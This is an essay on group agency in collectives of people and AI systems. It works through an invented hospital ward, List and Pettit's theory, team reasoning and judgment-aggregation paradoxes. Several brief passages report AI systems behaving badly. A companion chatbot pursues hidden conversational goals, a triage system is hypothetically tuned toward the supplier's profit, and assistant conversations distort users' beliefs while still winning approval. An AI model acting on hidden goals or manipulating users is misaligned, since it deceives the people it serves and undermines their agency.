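# Collectives of People and AI Systems: When They Act as One Agent and How Their Members Keep Their Own Agency

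## What it means for people and machines to act as one agent

People have long spoken of companies, courts and states as if they had wants and took actions, as when a company sues a rival or a state signs a treaty. Philosophers use the term "group agency" for the idea that some of this talk is literally true. On this view, a suitably organised group can have something like beliefs and goals, beyond those of its individual members, and act on them. The same idea now applies to groups that include machines. In a hospital, people, AI systems, robots and written rules can work together so closely that the simplest accurate way to describe events is to say what the whole system did.

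Philosophers and computer scientists ask when a group counts as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a safety reason for asking: several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that none of them has individually. Researchers in human-computer interaction ask how much agency a person keeps when working with AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that most of their evidence on cooperation concerns one person with one machine rather than larger mixed groups.

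### An invented ward

In an invented example, a hospital ward includes a patient recovering from pneumonia, a nurse, a doctor, an AI triage system that ranks patients by urgency, a delivery robot, a shared record system and the hospital's rules. Under those rules, a patient goes home once the record has four entries. The doctor must confirm that the infection is under control, and the nurse must confirm that the patient can walk and take tablets unaided. The triage system must score the patient's urgency below a fixed threshold, and the robot must log that it has delivered the take-home medicines. When the last entry arrives, the record system prints the discharge letter, books transport and releases the bed. The rules also set a target of two free beds. Whenever fewer are free, the triage system rescores every patient and the record system prompts staff for missing entries.

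One Thursday the robot leaves a bag of tablets at bed six, and a minute later the discharge letter prints. Nobody decided that the patient should go home on Thursday. The doctor answered a question about an infection, and would have said Friday if asked about discharge. The nurse answered a question about walking. The triage system produced a number, and the managers who wrote the rules had never heard of this patient. Yet "the ward discharged the patient" is true, so it cannot be shorthand for "the doctor discharged the patient", which is false.

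In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) discusses a real case of this kind, the 1987 sinking of the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in the English Channel, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the ferry company, but in the legal aftermath no individual was held responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List argues that contributing to a group's act does not make the act one's own, and that members are responsible for it only to the extent that they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. By that standard, the managers who wrote the ward's discharge rule bear more responsibility than the doctor, who thought she was only reporting on the state of a patient's lungs.

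### Agents, collectives and the people in them

List defines an agent as an entity that meets at least three conditions: it has states that represent how things are (roughly, its beliefs), it has states that encode how it would like things to be (its goals), and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. In his example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. An agent doesn't need a brain under this definition. List distinguishes biological, electronic and social "hardware" for agency, and the ward combines all three.

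Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. They describe seven capacities that a system may have more or less of:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and its possible actions
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- attaching expected values to the actions available
- selecting and starting an action
- planning over time and monitoring its own progress
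- learning from outcomes that differ from what it expected
- doing all this without outside control

The two accounts differ on whether simple machines are agents. List puts a robotic floor cleaner among systems of limited capacity, some of which he thinks might be best viewed as advanced tools. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny a smart vacuum cleaner some claim to being an agent, as long as one remembers how limited it is. The status of the ward's delivery robot is open to the same dispute.

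A collective is a set of people, AI systems, robots, institutions and infrastructure whose actions are coordinated. Its composition is who belongs to it, who decides what, what information goes where, and under which rules. The composition can change even when the members stay the same. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* describes Swedish primary care nurses whose triage moved to text messages. They lost what researchers called the "clinical ear", the ability to hear urgency in a caller's tone, breathing or hesitation, because that information no longer reached them.

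A participant is a person who belongs to a collective or acts through it. On the ward, the nurse, the doctor and the patient are participants, while the triage system and the robot are members of the collective but not participants. A bystander is a person affected by a collective, or by an AI assistant, that does not serve them. Suppose the patient in bed six has a daughter who must now take Friday off work to look after him. She is a bystander because the ward has affected her but has no obligations to her under its rules.

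### Tool, team and group agent

A tool serves someone else's purpose. When the nurse sends the robot for a drip stand, her goal explains the errand. A team consists of several agents who coordinate, each with intentions that fit the others'. When the nurse and the doctor turn a heavy patient together, their individual intentions explain the whole event. List's examples are workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They may share intentions and achieve something jointly, but the agents are still the individuals, not the group.

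A group agent is a collective that has something like beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. Corporations are the standard example. Chai and Railton note that a corporation can outlive all its members, own property that belongs to none of them, and stay politically neutral while all of them have political convictions. The members don't have to agree, either. The doctor's preference for Friday doesn't count against the ward being an agent, just as a director's dissent doesn't count against a company being one.

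The ward looks like a modest group agent. Its record describes how things stand, its rules set out what should happen, and its staff and machines act on both. When beds run short, its behaviour shifts towards the target of two free beds, whoever is on duty. It learns poorly, because nothing in the rules moves the urgency line when discharged patients come back ill. A sceptic can fairly object that the target belongs to the managers and that the ward merely carries it out, as a thermostat keeps the temperature someone else has set. List answers such doubts by arguing that we are provisionally justified in ascribing agency to a collective when we cannot explain its behaviour without doing so. It is less clear whether this ward meets that condition than whether a firm or a state does.

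A person and a machine can work closely together without forming a group agent. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", an AI companion that pursued conversational goals the participants did not know about. Control of the conversation passed back and forth turn by turn. The researchers use "hybrid agency" to describe cases in which the parties jointly shape outcomes that neither could have produced alone. But a conversation can be a joint product even if the pair has no aim beyond those of the person and the chatbot.

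Still, the behaviour of mixed groups is hard to predict from their parts. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) starts from the view that we cannot deduce what such networks do collectively from the behaviour of the people alone or the machines alone. Someone who studied only the ward's staff, or only its software, would not have predicted the Thursday discharge.

### What a participant can understand, choose and influence

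Whether a collective acts as one agent is a separate question from what happens to the agency of the people in it. Yun and colleagues, drawing on earlier theory, define human agency as the capacity to act intentionally and reflectively, to make choices and to influence outcomes. This definition suggests three dimensions of agency for a participant in a collective.

**Understanding** is a participant's ability to know what the collective is doing and why, and what part they play in it. **Choice** covers a participant's real options, including refusing, overriding, delegating and leaving. **Influence** is how much a participant's input changes the collective's goals and actions.

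A member's influence and understanding can move in opposite directions. Before the triage system arrived, the nurse chose her own order of visits and could give a reason for each. Now she works down a ranked list and sees fourteen patients a shift instead of ten. When she types a worry into the record, the system reorders the list within a minute, whereas her worries used to wait for the doctor's round. The reordering counts as influence, though the faster pace alone would not. But she understands less than before, because the ranking combines dozens of measurements and she cannot tell why bed nine has moved above bed two.

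Other changes to the ward would involve other trade-offs. If the hospital showed the reasons for every ranking but, for consistency, ended the doctor's right to override it, the doctor would understand the rankings better but have less choice. If the hospital let patients choose between going home, a rehabilitation unit and a visiting nurse, but dissolved the patients' council that voted on the discharge rules, each patient would have more options, but patients as a group would have less say in what the ward is for.

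Interviews with real nurses describe both sides of the first trade. For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) spoke to 18 nurses at two Shanghai hospitals. One nurse said that AI triage gives quick suggestions and shortens the time nurses need to decide. Another said that nurses don't know how the system reaches its judgments and could use it confidently only once they did. Only 10 of the 18 had ever used such a system, and the two comments came from different people, so the study shows what nurses hope and fear more than what happened to any one of them. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* gives a firmer number for speed, a 23% fall in average triage time at one Chinese emergency department. The worries about transparency in that review come from a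 pilot in Jordan, so it doesn't show the gain and the loss in the same place either.

The trade-off may also be avoidable. *Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice* (Scott, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI in clinical use. Nurses rated a system's outputs as higher quality when they could interpret them, and reported benefits mainly where they had training and the software fitted their work. The literature search ended in September 2023, so the review leaves out nearly all the systems now on sale.

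The dimensions can occur separately, but they also depend on one another. Triage nurses remain responsible for judging urgency, as *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* notes, and may have to justify accepting or overriding an AI recommendation. A nurse who cannot see the reasons for a ranking would struggle to defend overriding it. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) finds a similar dependence in education, where it divides a learner's authority into task agency, cognitive agency and interaction agency, which is authority over when and how the AI takes part. More understanding is not always welcome. When Yun and colleagues revealed Day's hidden strategies, some participants felt that they had glimpsed the puppet strings, while others felt empowered.

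Other researchers divide the subject differently. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025) separates agency, the intentional starting of something, from control, the operational means of carrying it out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the three dimensions. They ask whether a person's beliefs are accurate, whether their value judgments are authentically their own, and whether their actions fit their values. In one of their examples, someone wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so an AI drafts a public comment on their behalf that misstates their position. The person saw the facts correctly and judged by their own values, but the comment did not fit those values.

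The middle item on that list has no counterpart among understanding, choice and influence. Those three dimensions measure what a participant can know and do, not whose values she is acting on. A nurse might understand the ward, have every option open and influence its decisions, and so show no loss on any of the three, even if everything she did served priorities she had absorbed from the triage system without noticing.

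### Two questions that are easy to run together

The ward may or may not be an effective agent, meaning one that reliably reaches its goals as circumstances change. In either case, its participants may have more or less agency than before.

| The whole | Its participants | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | More agency | The screen displays the reasons for each ranking, the nurse can change the order, and her changes stick. Patients get the right care sooner. |
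| Effective | Less agency | Beds free up on time and few patients return ill. The nurse follows a list that she can neither read nor refuse, and the patient learns of his discharge when the tablets arrive. |
| Ineffective | More agency | Staff and patients can rewrite any rule at a weekly meeting, where everyone knows the issues and every vote counts. Each meeting reverses the last, and the ward pursues no goal for long. |
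| Ineffective | Less agency | The triage system and the discharge rules give conflicting orders, and the hospital forbids overrides. Patients wait, and nobody can explain why or do anything about it. |

The table treats the participants as a single group, though a change that helps the nurse may well harm the patient. It also leaves the point of comparison for "before" unspecified. The nurse might do better today than she did a year ago, but if the triage system failed tonight, she might do worse than she would have without it a year ago. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises learning experiments with 1,222 participants that give a reason to take this possibility seriously. AI assistance improved people's immediate performance but harmed their later performance without it. The harm was mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

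Asking participants whether they are satisfied will not settle the matter. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that an exchange might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers acknowledge that users may really want to defer. Whether or not they do, a ward whose staff are satisfied could belong in any row of the table.

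Researchers disagree about which combinations to expect. Some think hybrid collectives will extend what people can do. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), for example, describes mixed groups of people and AI as the next step in a long growth of social intelligence. Others expect the members to lose independence as the collective gains it. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people will also lose their hold on the economy and culture as AI displaces them from the roles through which they now steer both.

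## When a group counts as an agent

A collective can gain agency at its members' expense only if a collective can have agency at all. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed three conditions for agency: states that represent the world, states that motivate, and a capacity to act on both. The ward met these conditions in a modest way. They are functional conditions, which means they depend on what a state does, whatever it consists of. An entry in the shared record can therefore serve as a belief if the ward acts on it and corrects it when the facts change.

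### What the conditions demand

A state can do that job too badly to count. Suppose the ward kept two records, one showing bed six as free and the other as occupied. A porter would wheel in a new patient while the nurse was still treating the old one, and an observer could not say what the ward took to be true. List notes that group agents, like AI systems, must meet certain standards of rationality as wholes to function well. Groups find this hard because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma.

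The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends testing whether something is an agent by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating it as though it had beliefs and goals and seeing whether its behaviour becomes predictable. This makes a firm's behaviour much easier to predict, but not a volcano's. Dennett thinks being an agent is just passing this test, while List treats passing only as evidence that the thing really has beliefs and goals. The difference would matter if an engineer inspected the ward's software and found that the target of two free beds had no effect, and that beds came free at the right times because of the staff rota. Dennett could still call the ward an agent as long as the predictions held, but List would have to reconsider.

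In his 2021 paper, List extends the account from corporations to AI. He describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on people instead of circuits. Both gather information from several sources and must revise their beliefs as new information arrives. But they relate to people differently. People make up a corporation, so its members' actions, under its rules, determine what it does. The designers of an AI system only cause it to exist, as parents cause a child to exist, and once it is running, it may need little or no human input.

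A ward with both human staff and AI systems fits neither description. Staff and patients might behave identically on two days, and the ward might still discharge a given patient on only one of them because a software update had changed his urgency score.

This makes blame harder to place. List worries about "responsibility gaps", in which the people involved together bear less responsibility than one person would have borne for doing the same thing. He suggests that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to be a moral agent, someone has accepted liability for what it does, or both. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that moral AI is too much to ask for, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking quality. It adds that liability agreements plausibly fill a gap only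 where there is an independent case for holding the group responsible.

### Moral and legal agents

Moral agency requires more than meeting List's conditions, and the law has its own standards. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its locus (human or non-human). Moral agency depends on inner motives and intentions. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting, as an adult does by signing a contract. The three dimensions give eight types, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them.

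| Type | Typical case | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who acts rightly or wrongly | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that owns property and can sue | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation that bears guilt for past crimes | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
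| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation with moral duties of its own | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal or AI system with legal standing | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system that is a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie counts a collective as human only if it consists of human individuals considered as such. The ward includes a robot and a triage system, so it counts as non-human, as corporations do. The law already deals with such collectives, since the hospital that runs the ward can sign contracts and be sued. Whether they can be morally responsible is still contested among philosophers. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) workshop opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy.

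The typology lacks a category that this subject needs. Fourie reads List as concerned mainly with moral agency, but List distinguishes intentional agency, which requires only the three conditions, from moral agency, which requires more. A ward could pursue its bed target effectively without being a moral agent or a legal person.

### Spreading agency across members

The three conditions apply to the whole, so no single member has to meet them. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author, divides an agent's work into four parts that different systems can supply:

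- goals, the things it is trying to achieve
- situational awareness, its understanding of the relevant parts of the world
- planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that serve the goals
- implementation capacity, the ability to carry those actions out

People already divide goals, awareness, planning and execution among themselves. Someone who consults a coach relies on the coach only for planning, and keeps her goals, her knowledge of her own life and her ability to act. A patient who sees a doctor for tests and a prescription to take at home relies on the doctor for awareness as well as planning. An employee who builds a website to a brief supplies the execution and some local planning, without knowing all the firm's reasons for wanting it. A doctor acting on the wishes of a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals.

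On the ward, the managers wrote the goal into the rules, and the shared record holds most of the awareness. The triage system does much of the planning by ranking the patients, and the nurse and the robot carry out the plan. No member has all four parts. Connections that Cotton-Barratt calls "scaffolding" pass information between the parts. If the record system failed, the ward might stop being an agent until the system was restored, even though every member would still be there.

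The split also means that a nurse who only carries out the plan can do her job perfectly without knowing what it is for. The planning may also fail to serve the intended goal. The essay compares this to a human adviser with a conflict of interest, and suggests that builders of planning systems might introduce goals by accident or on purpose. If the triage software's supplier had tuned it to favour patients whose treatment earned the hospital more, the ward would be pursuing a different goal from the one in the managers' rules.

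The boundary of such an agent is hard to draw. When the ward pays a private ambulance firm to take patients home, the ambulance crew could count as part of the ward's implementation capacity or as a separate agent selling a service. The essay poses this puzzle without solving it, and one of its authors later wrote that it raised many more questions than it answered. It shows that the parts of agency can be located in different places, but gives no rule for when they add up to one agent.

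### Shared intentions and joint commitments

Other philosophers start from people doing things together. Michael Bratman sees an intention as a lasting mental state that guides smaller plans, as an intention to paint the house guides buying paint and cleaning the walls. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) explains how he extends this view to intentions shared by two people. Each intends that the two of them do something together by fitting their smaller plans together, and each is ready to respond to the other and help. Two singers in a duet, for example, adjust to each other throughout the song without needing a group mind.

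The delivery robot couldn't share an intention in this sense, because it steers round the nurse just as it steers round a trolley. A more capable AI agent might keep track of the nurse's plan for the shift, notice that she had fallen behind and rearrange its own deliveries to help. Such a system could qualify if an intention is whatever plays that guiding role, but if an intention must belong to a conscious mind, the system would have to be conscious. This disagreement about what an intention is would also arise for a machine working alone.

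Margaret Gilbert instead holds that people become a "plural subject" by exchanging commitments, and that anyone who makes such a commitment thereby takes on an obligation to uphold it. Gold and Sugden stress that this is a claim about what commitment means, not a moral demand. An AI system can easily produce the words "I'll bring the drip stand at three", but to make a joint commitment with a nurse, it would also have to be under an obligation to her to bring it. If the system failed to do so, she would probably report a fault, and any complaint about a broken promise would go to the hospital or the supplier.

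A corporation has no mind, but it can take on obligations, at least in law, because it has assets to lose and officers who are accountable for it. An AI system given comparable standing would be one of Fourie's controversial cases. For now, Bratman's conditions look easier for AI to meet than Gilbert's.

But neither account explains the Thursday discharge. The doctor, the nurse and the triage system shared no intention to send the patient home and made no commitment to do it. Shared intentions and joint commitments explain how a team holds together, but a group agent can act through members who don't know what they are jointly doing.

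### From "What should I do?" to "What should we do?"

Economists and philosophers have taken a third approach to collective agency, which is to ask who decides. In standard game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, each person asks what she herself should do. Susan Hurley argued in 1989 that people should consider which units of agency are possible in their circumstances and ask which of these should exist. A unit of agency is the individual or group for which the question "what should be done?" is asked and answered. Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the idea into theories of team reasoning, and Gold and Sugden set out the logic of that reasoning step by step.

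The simplest case for it is a game called Hi-Lo. Suppose the nurse and the robot must meet at cupboard A or cupboard B to hand over medicines, and cannot communicate beforehand. The numbers are payoffs, the nurse's first, and measure how well an outcome serves each party's aims.

| | Robot goes to A | Robot goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse goes to A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Nurse goes to B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

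The nurse and the robot should clearly meet at A, but asking "What should I do?" doesn't let the nurse rule out B. If she thinks the robot will go to A with probability p, going to A is worth 2p to her and going to B is worth 1 − p, so A is better only if p is above one third. To estimate p, she has to consider where the robot expects her to go, since a rational robot that expected her at B would go to B. The robot's expectation depends on what it thinks she expects of it, and so on without end. Meeting at A is stable, in that neither would gain by switching alone, but so is meeting at B.

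She could assume that the robot is equally likely to go to either cupboard, which would make A worth 1 and B worth a half. Gold and Sugden agree that she should then choose A, but they argue that the assumption doesn't follow from knowing that both parties are rational.

Now suppose she asks, "What should we do?" There are four combinations of choices, worth 2, 1, 0 and 0 to each party. The best is for both to go to A, so her part is to go to A. She doesn't need to predict the robot's choice, provided that both treat the pair as the unit of agency and this is common knowledge between them. In Hi-Lo experiments, the overwhelming majority of people choose the better option, even when it has a neutral label.

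The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder case because the parties' interests conflict. Suppose the nurse competes for beds with an AI agent that makes requests for the neighbouring ward. Each can report its patients' urgency honestly or exaggerate it. If both are honest, the beds go to the right patients and each scores 3. If both exaggerate, the reports are useless and each scores 1. If only one exaggerates, it scores 4 and the honest party scores −3. Each party scores higher by exaggerating whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats −3, but both score higher when both are honest than when both exaggerate.

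The economist Ken Binmore regards any argument for honesty here as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that if the payoffs capture what the players want, a rational player must exaggerate, and if she doesn't, the payoffs were wrong. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs capture what each player wants as an individual. A player who sees the problem as one "for us" pursues what the pair wants, which can differ from what she wants as an individual.

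Making the players kinder is not enough either. Suppose the nurse and the AI agent each care only about the average of their two payoffs. That average is 3 if both are honest, 1 if both exaggerate and 0.5 if only one is honest. This is another version of Hi-Lo, because it has two stable outcomes and an individual reasoner has no way to choose between them. Gold and Sugden make the same argument with different numbers, and conclude that the unit of agency has to change along with the payoffs.

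### When a partner may not reason as a team member

Theorists disagree about how people come to think as "we". Hurley holds that a rational person can choose to, while Bacharach thought it happens to people, depending on how they see a situation, much as one drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. A player may see the Prisoner's Dilemma as a shared problem or as a chance for the other side to cheat. A team reasoner must therefore allow for a partner who sees it the other way.

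Bacharach's method is to pick the best plan for the pair, knowing that each player will follow it only if he or she reasons as a team member. Call the probability of that w, the same for both players and independent between them, and suppose that anyone who doesn't reason as a team member exaggerates. With the payoffs above, a plan of mutual honesty has three possible results:

- both follow it, with probability w², for an average payoff of 3
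- only one follows it, with probability 2w(1 − w), for an average of 0.5
- neither follows it, with probability (1 − w)², for an average of 1

The expected average is 3w² + w(1 − w) + (1 − w)², which simplifies to 1 − w + 3w². A plan for both to exaggerate gives 1 for certain, so honesty is the better plan only when 3w² > w, which means w is above one third. The honest plan averages 0.92 at w = 0.2 and 1.25 at w = 0.5. A plan for one side to be honest while the other exaggerates never averages more than 1.

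At w = 0.4, the honest plan is worth 1.08 on average, slightly more than mutual exaggeration. But a team reasoner, who follows the plan, can expect −0.6, while a player who ignores it can expect 2.2. Sugden's version of team reasoning protects the team reasoner from this loss, because it has her do her part only when she has reason to believe that the others will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it.

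Bacharach's w describes human psychology, and there is no reason to expect the same value for a person and a machine. If the AI agent were certain to follow the team's plan, honesty would be the better plan as long as the nurse's probability of following it exceeded one fifth. A developer might build an agent that dependable. But on Sugden's account, the nurse would also need some reason to believe the developer had succeeded, such as a long record of honest requests.

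It is at least plausible that people use team reasoning. Gold and Sugden report that typically 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperate in experiments where strangers play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Some of them may cooperate because they are kind or prone to guilt, so this range is not an estimate of w.

There is less evidence about AI partners, and it is less direct. *Interacting with Man or Machine* (2024) paired people with either other people or AI on an interactive reasoning task. People did much better with human partners on simple versions of the task, and better with AI on difficult versions. The kind of partner affects how well people reason, but the experiment did not measure whether they reasoned as "I" or as "we". There is even less research on larger groups that mix people and AI.

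Even a direct test would be hard to design, because a player who chooses A in Hi-Lo may be using team reasoning or may just be guessing that the machine picks at random. An experimenter would have to hold constant the players' kindness and their forecasts of the AI's behaviour, and change only whether they saw themselves and the AI as one unit. For now, it isn't safe to assume that a nurse who works smoothly with an AI system thinks of the two of them as "we".

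### Do only individuals act?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of group agents. Kirk Ludwig is a prominent current defender of the view that only individuals act, and Fourie traces two older versions of it. Shortly after the Second World War, H. D. Lewis argued that respect for individual dignity requires us to recognise that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do. Manuel Velasquez later argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He held that people literally have beliefs and intentions because they have conscious minds, while groups have them only in an "as if" sense.

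Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with a rival one in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*. The rival account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experiments, holds that individuals coordinate their intentions. List replies that we cannot explain some groups' behaviour without treating them as agents. This reply is weak for the ward, because an observer with enough time could probably explain the discharge by listing the four entries and the rule that joined them.

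Team reasoning offers a more modest reply. The nurse who asks "what should we do?" is an individual who thinks and acts for herself, so a sceptic can accept everything Gold and Sugden claim about her reasoning without believing in group minds. But machines make Velasquez's position more awkward. When the triage system moves a patient down the list overnight and the ward acts on it, the decision may not originate with any human member. Velasquez could trace it back to the designers, who had never heard of the patient, or deny that anyone acted, but either answer would be hard to give the patient's family.

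### Is agency a property at all?

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption behind most of the accounts above that agency is something a person, a machine or a group has. They argue that people attribute agency to one another in particular situations, and that this attribution is tied to who is accountable for what. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's statement that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". Their evidence includes a study in which some people found a chatbot agent-like after talking to it and others did not.

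Timaite and Castelle also examined six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six included control over behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability, an expectation that an agent will return favours. They think leaving out accountability suits companies, which can shift blame for a harmful product onto the "agent" they have sold.

That is a good reason to be careful with the word. If the hospital told the patient in bed six only that "the ward" had discharged him, it would be protecting somebody from blame. But on List's account, members can be responsible as well as the group. The relational account also has trouble explaining the ward's behaviour. Observers may disagree about what to call it, but the ward starts rescoring patients when beds run short whether or not anyone regards it as an agent.

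The relational account is stronger on joint commitment. Whether the robot can owe the nurse a drip stand depends largely on whether people and institutions are prepared to hold it to its commitments, and inspecting its software could not settle the question.

### Do the theories exclude machines by definition?

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that theories of collective agency are too centered on humans. It argues that Bratman, Gilbert and others base collective intentions on shared consciousness and so exclude AI by definition, however well a mixed system works. This criticism seems too broad, because Bratman's conditions, as Gold and Sugden describe them, concern plans that fit together and require consciousness only if having a plan does. List's three conditions also already allow for machines.

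The paper proposes that a mixed system is a collective agent if it meets three functional criteria. Its human and AI parts must have aligned goals. Their abilities must complement each other, as when a doctor understands a patient's circumstances and an AI system finds patterns in thousands of scans. Their interaction must also be stable enough to withstand errors and changing conditions, and it may not be if the AI receives data unlike anything in its training.

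Criteria this broad risk counting too many things as group agents. A driver and a satnav share a destination, have different strengths and work together every day, yet few people would call them a group agent. To exclude such cases, the paper distinguishes contributions that form part of the collective's thinking from those that only serve it as instruments. This distinction is hard to apply on the ward. The robot looks like an instrument because a porter could replace it, but a second doctor could also replace the first, and nobody would call the doctor an instrument for that reason.

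Some theories exclude machines for reasons that have little to do with human minds. Enactivists, who ground agency in how living things maintain themselves, require an agent to set its own boundary, have standards that come from its own survival, and regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to current large language models and concluded that the models are not agents. The ward would probably fail the conditions too, because the hospital set its boundary and could close it without the ward doing anything to stay open.

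## Combining members' judgments into one view

The ward can't work as one agent if its beliefs conflict, as with the two bed records, so whatever it decides about the patient in bed six has to fit what else it accepts. But it forms its beliefs from what its members tell it, and members disagree.

A group's earlier judgments can also constrain its later ones. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a political party that announces tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, each time after a majority vote. When the members vote in September on cutting other spending, the party must either accept what its earlier votes imply or reverse one of them. A group that wants a consistent view will sometimes have to overrule its own majority.

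### Three consistent members, one inconsistent ward

Suppose the hospital replaces the four entries in the record with a vote. The nurse, the doctor and the AI triage system each judge whether the patient is stable and whether care at home is available. Under the new rule, the ward discharges him if both are true and keeps him otherwise.

| | Stable? | Care at home available? | Discharge? |
|---|---|---|---|
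| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. If the ward follows the majority on every question, it accepts that the patient meets both conditions for discharge but refuses to discharge him. This can happen because a different majority supports each condition. The nurse and the doctor answer that he is stable, the nurse and the AI system answer that he has care at home, and only the nurse answers yes to both.

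The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. A court may have to decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit argue that any group that must answer connected questions can face the same discursive dilemma. In their more extreme example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the sacrifice is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet for each condition, a majority believes it is met.

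### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit proved that none will do, if the rule has to meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it gives the same result if members swap their judgments with one another, so nobody's vote has special weight.
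- **Systematicity:** it treats all propositions alike. The group's answer on each depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They also require the group's judgments to be as rational as its members'. The group must accept each proposition or its negation (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept whatever follows from what it accepts (deductive closure). According to the theorem, no rule can meet all these requirements for a group of two or more members whose questions include two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

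The ward's vote is enough to prove the theorem for three members. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the ward accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. "He is stable", "he has care at home" and "these are not both true" have two supporters each, so the ward must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that both conditions hold, and therefore that he is stable, which it has rejected.

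The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter and one opponent to each of the three propositions. In even-numbered groups, a tie between a claim and its denial causes the contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so rules that require two thirds or let the minority win also fail.

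Similar problems arise when members give numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026), three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third. But the median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros in total, although the first two medians imply a total of 2,756 billion. Averages don't multiply correctly either. Dietrich and List prove a new theorem, with slightly different conditions, for cases where a constraint ties three or more quantities together. A ward would face the same problem if it estimated tomorrow's patients, the nursing hours each would need and the total hours.

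### Whose judgment gives way

Groups do form consistent views, so they must be giving up one of the conditions. The ward has three obvious ways to do it.

| Procedure | The ward's view | Whose influence falls |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion | Stable, care available, discharge | The doctor and the AI system, who both oppose discharge |
| Vote only on the conclusion | No discharge | The nurse on the outcome, and every member on the reasons for it |
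| Let the doctor decide | Stable, no care available, no discharge | The nurse and the AI system on everything |

Voting on the premises breaks systematicity, because the ward handles "discharge" differently from the other two questions. Every member keeps an equal vote on the facts, and the ward can explain its decision. But somebody has to choose which questions are the premises, and that person may influence the ward more than anyone who votes on them. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, a doctor might find it easier to judge whether this patient would be safe at home tonight than to judge either condition separately.

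The doctor can also get her way by misreporting. If she says that the patient is unstable, the nurse is the only member still reporting stability, so the discharge does not go ahead. Dietrich and List show that when constraints connect three or more questions, members can sometimes gain by misreporting under any procedure that accepts all consistent inputs, produces consistent outputs, treats members equally and is neutral between rival views.

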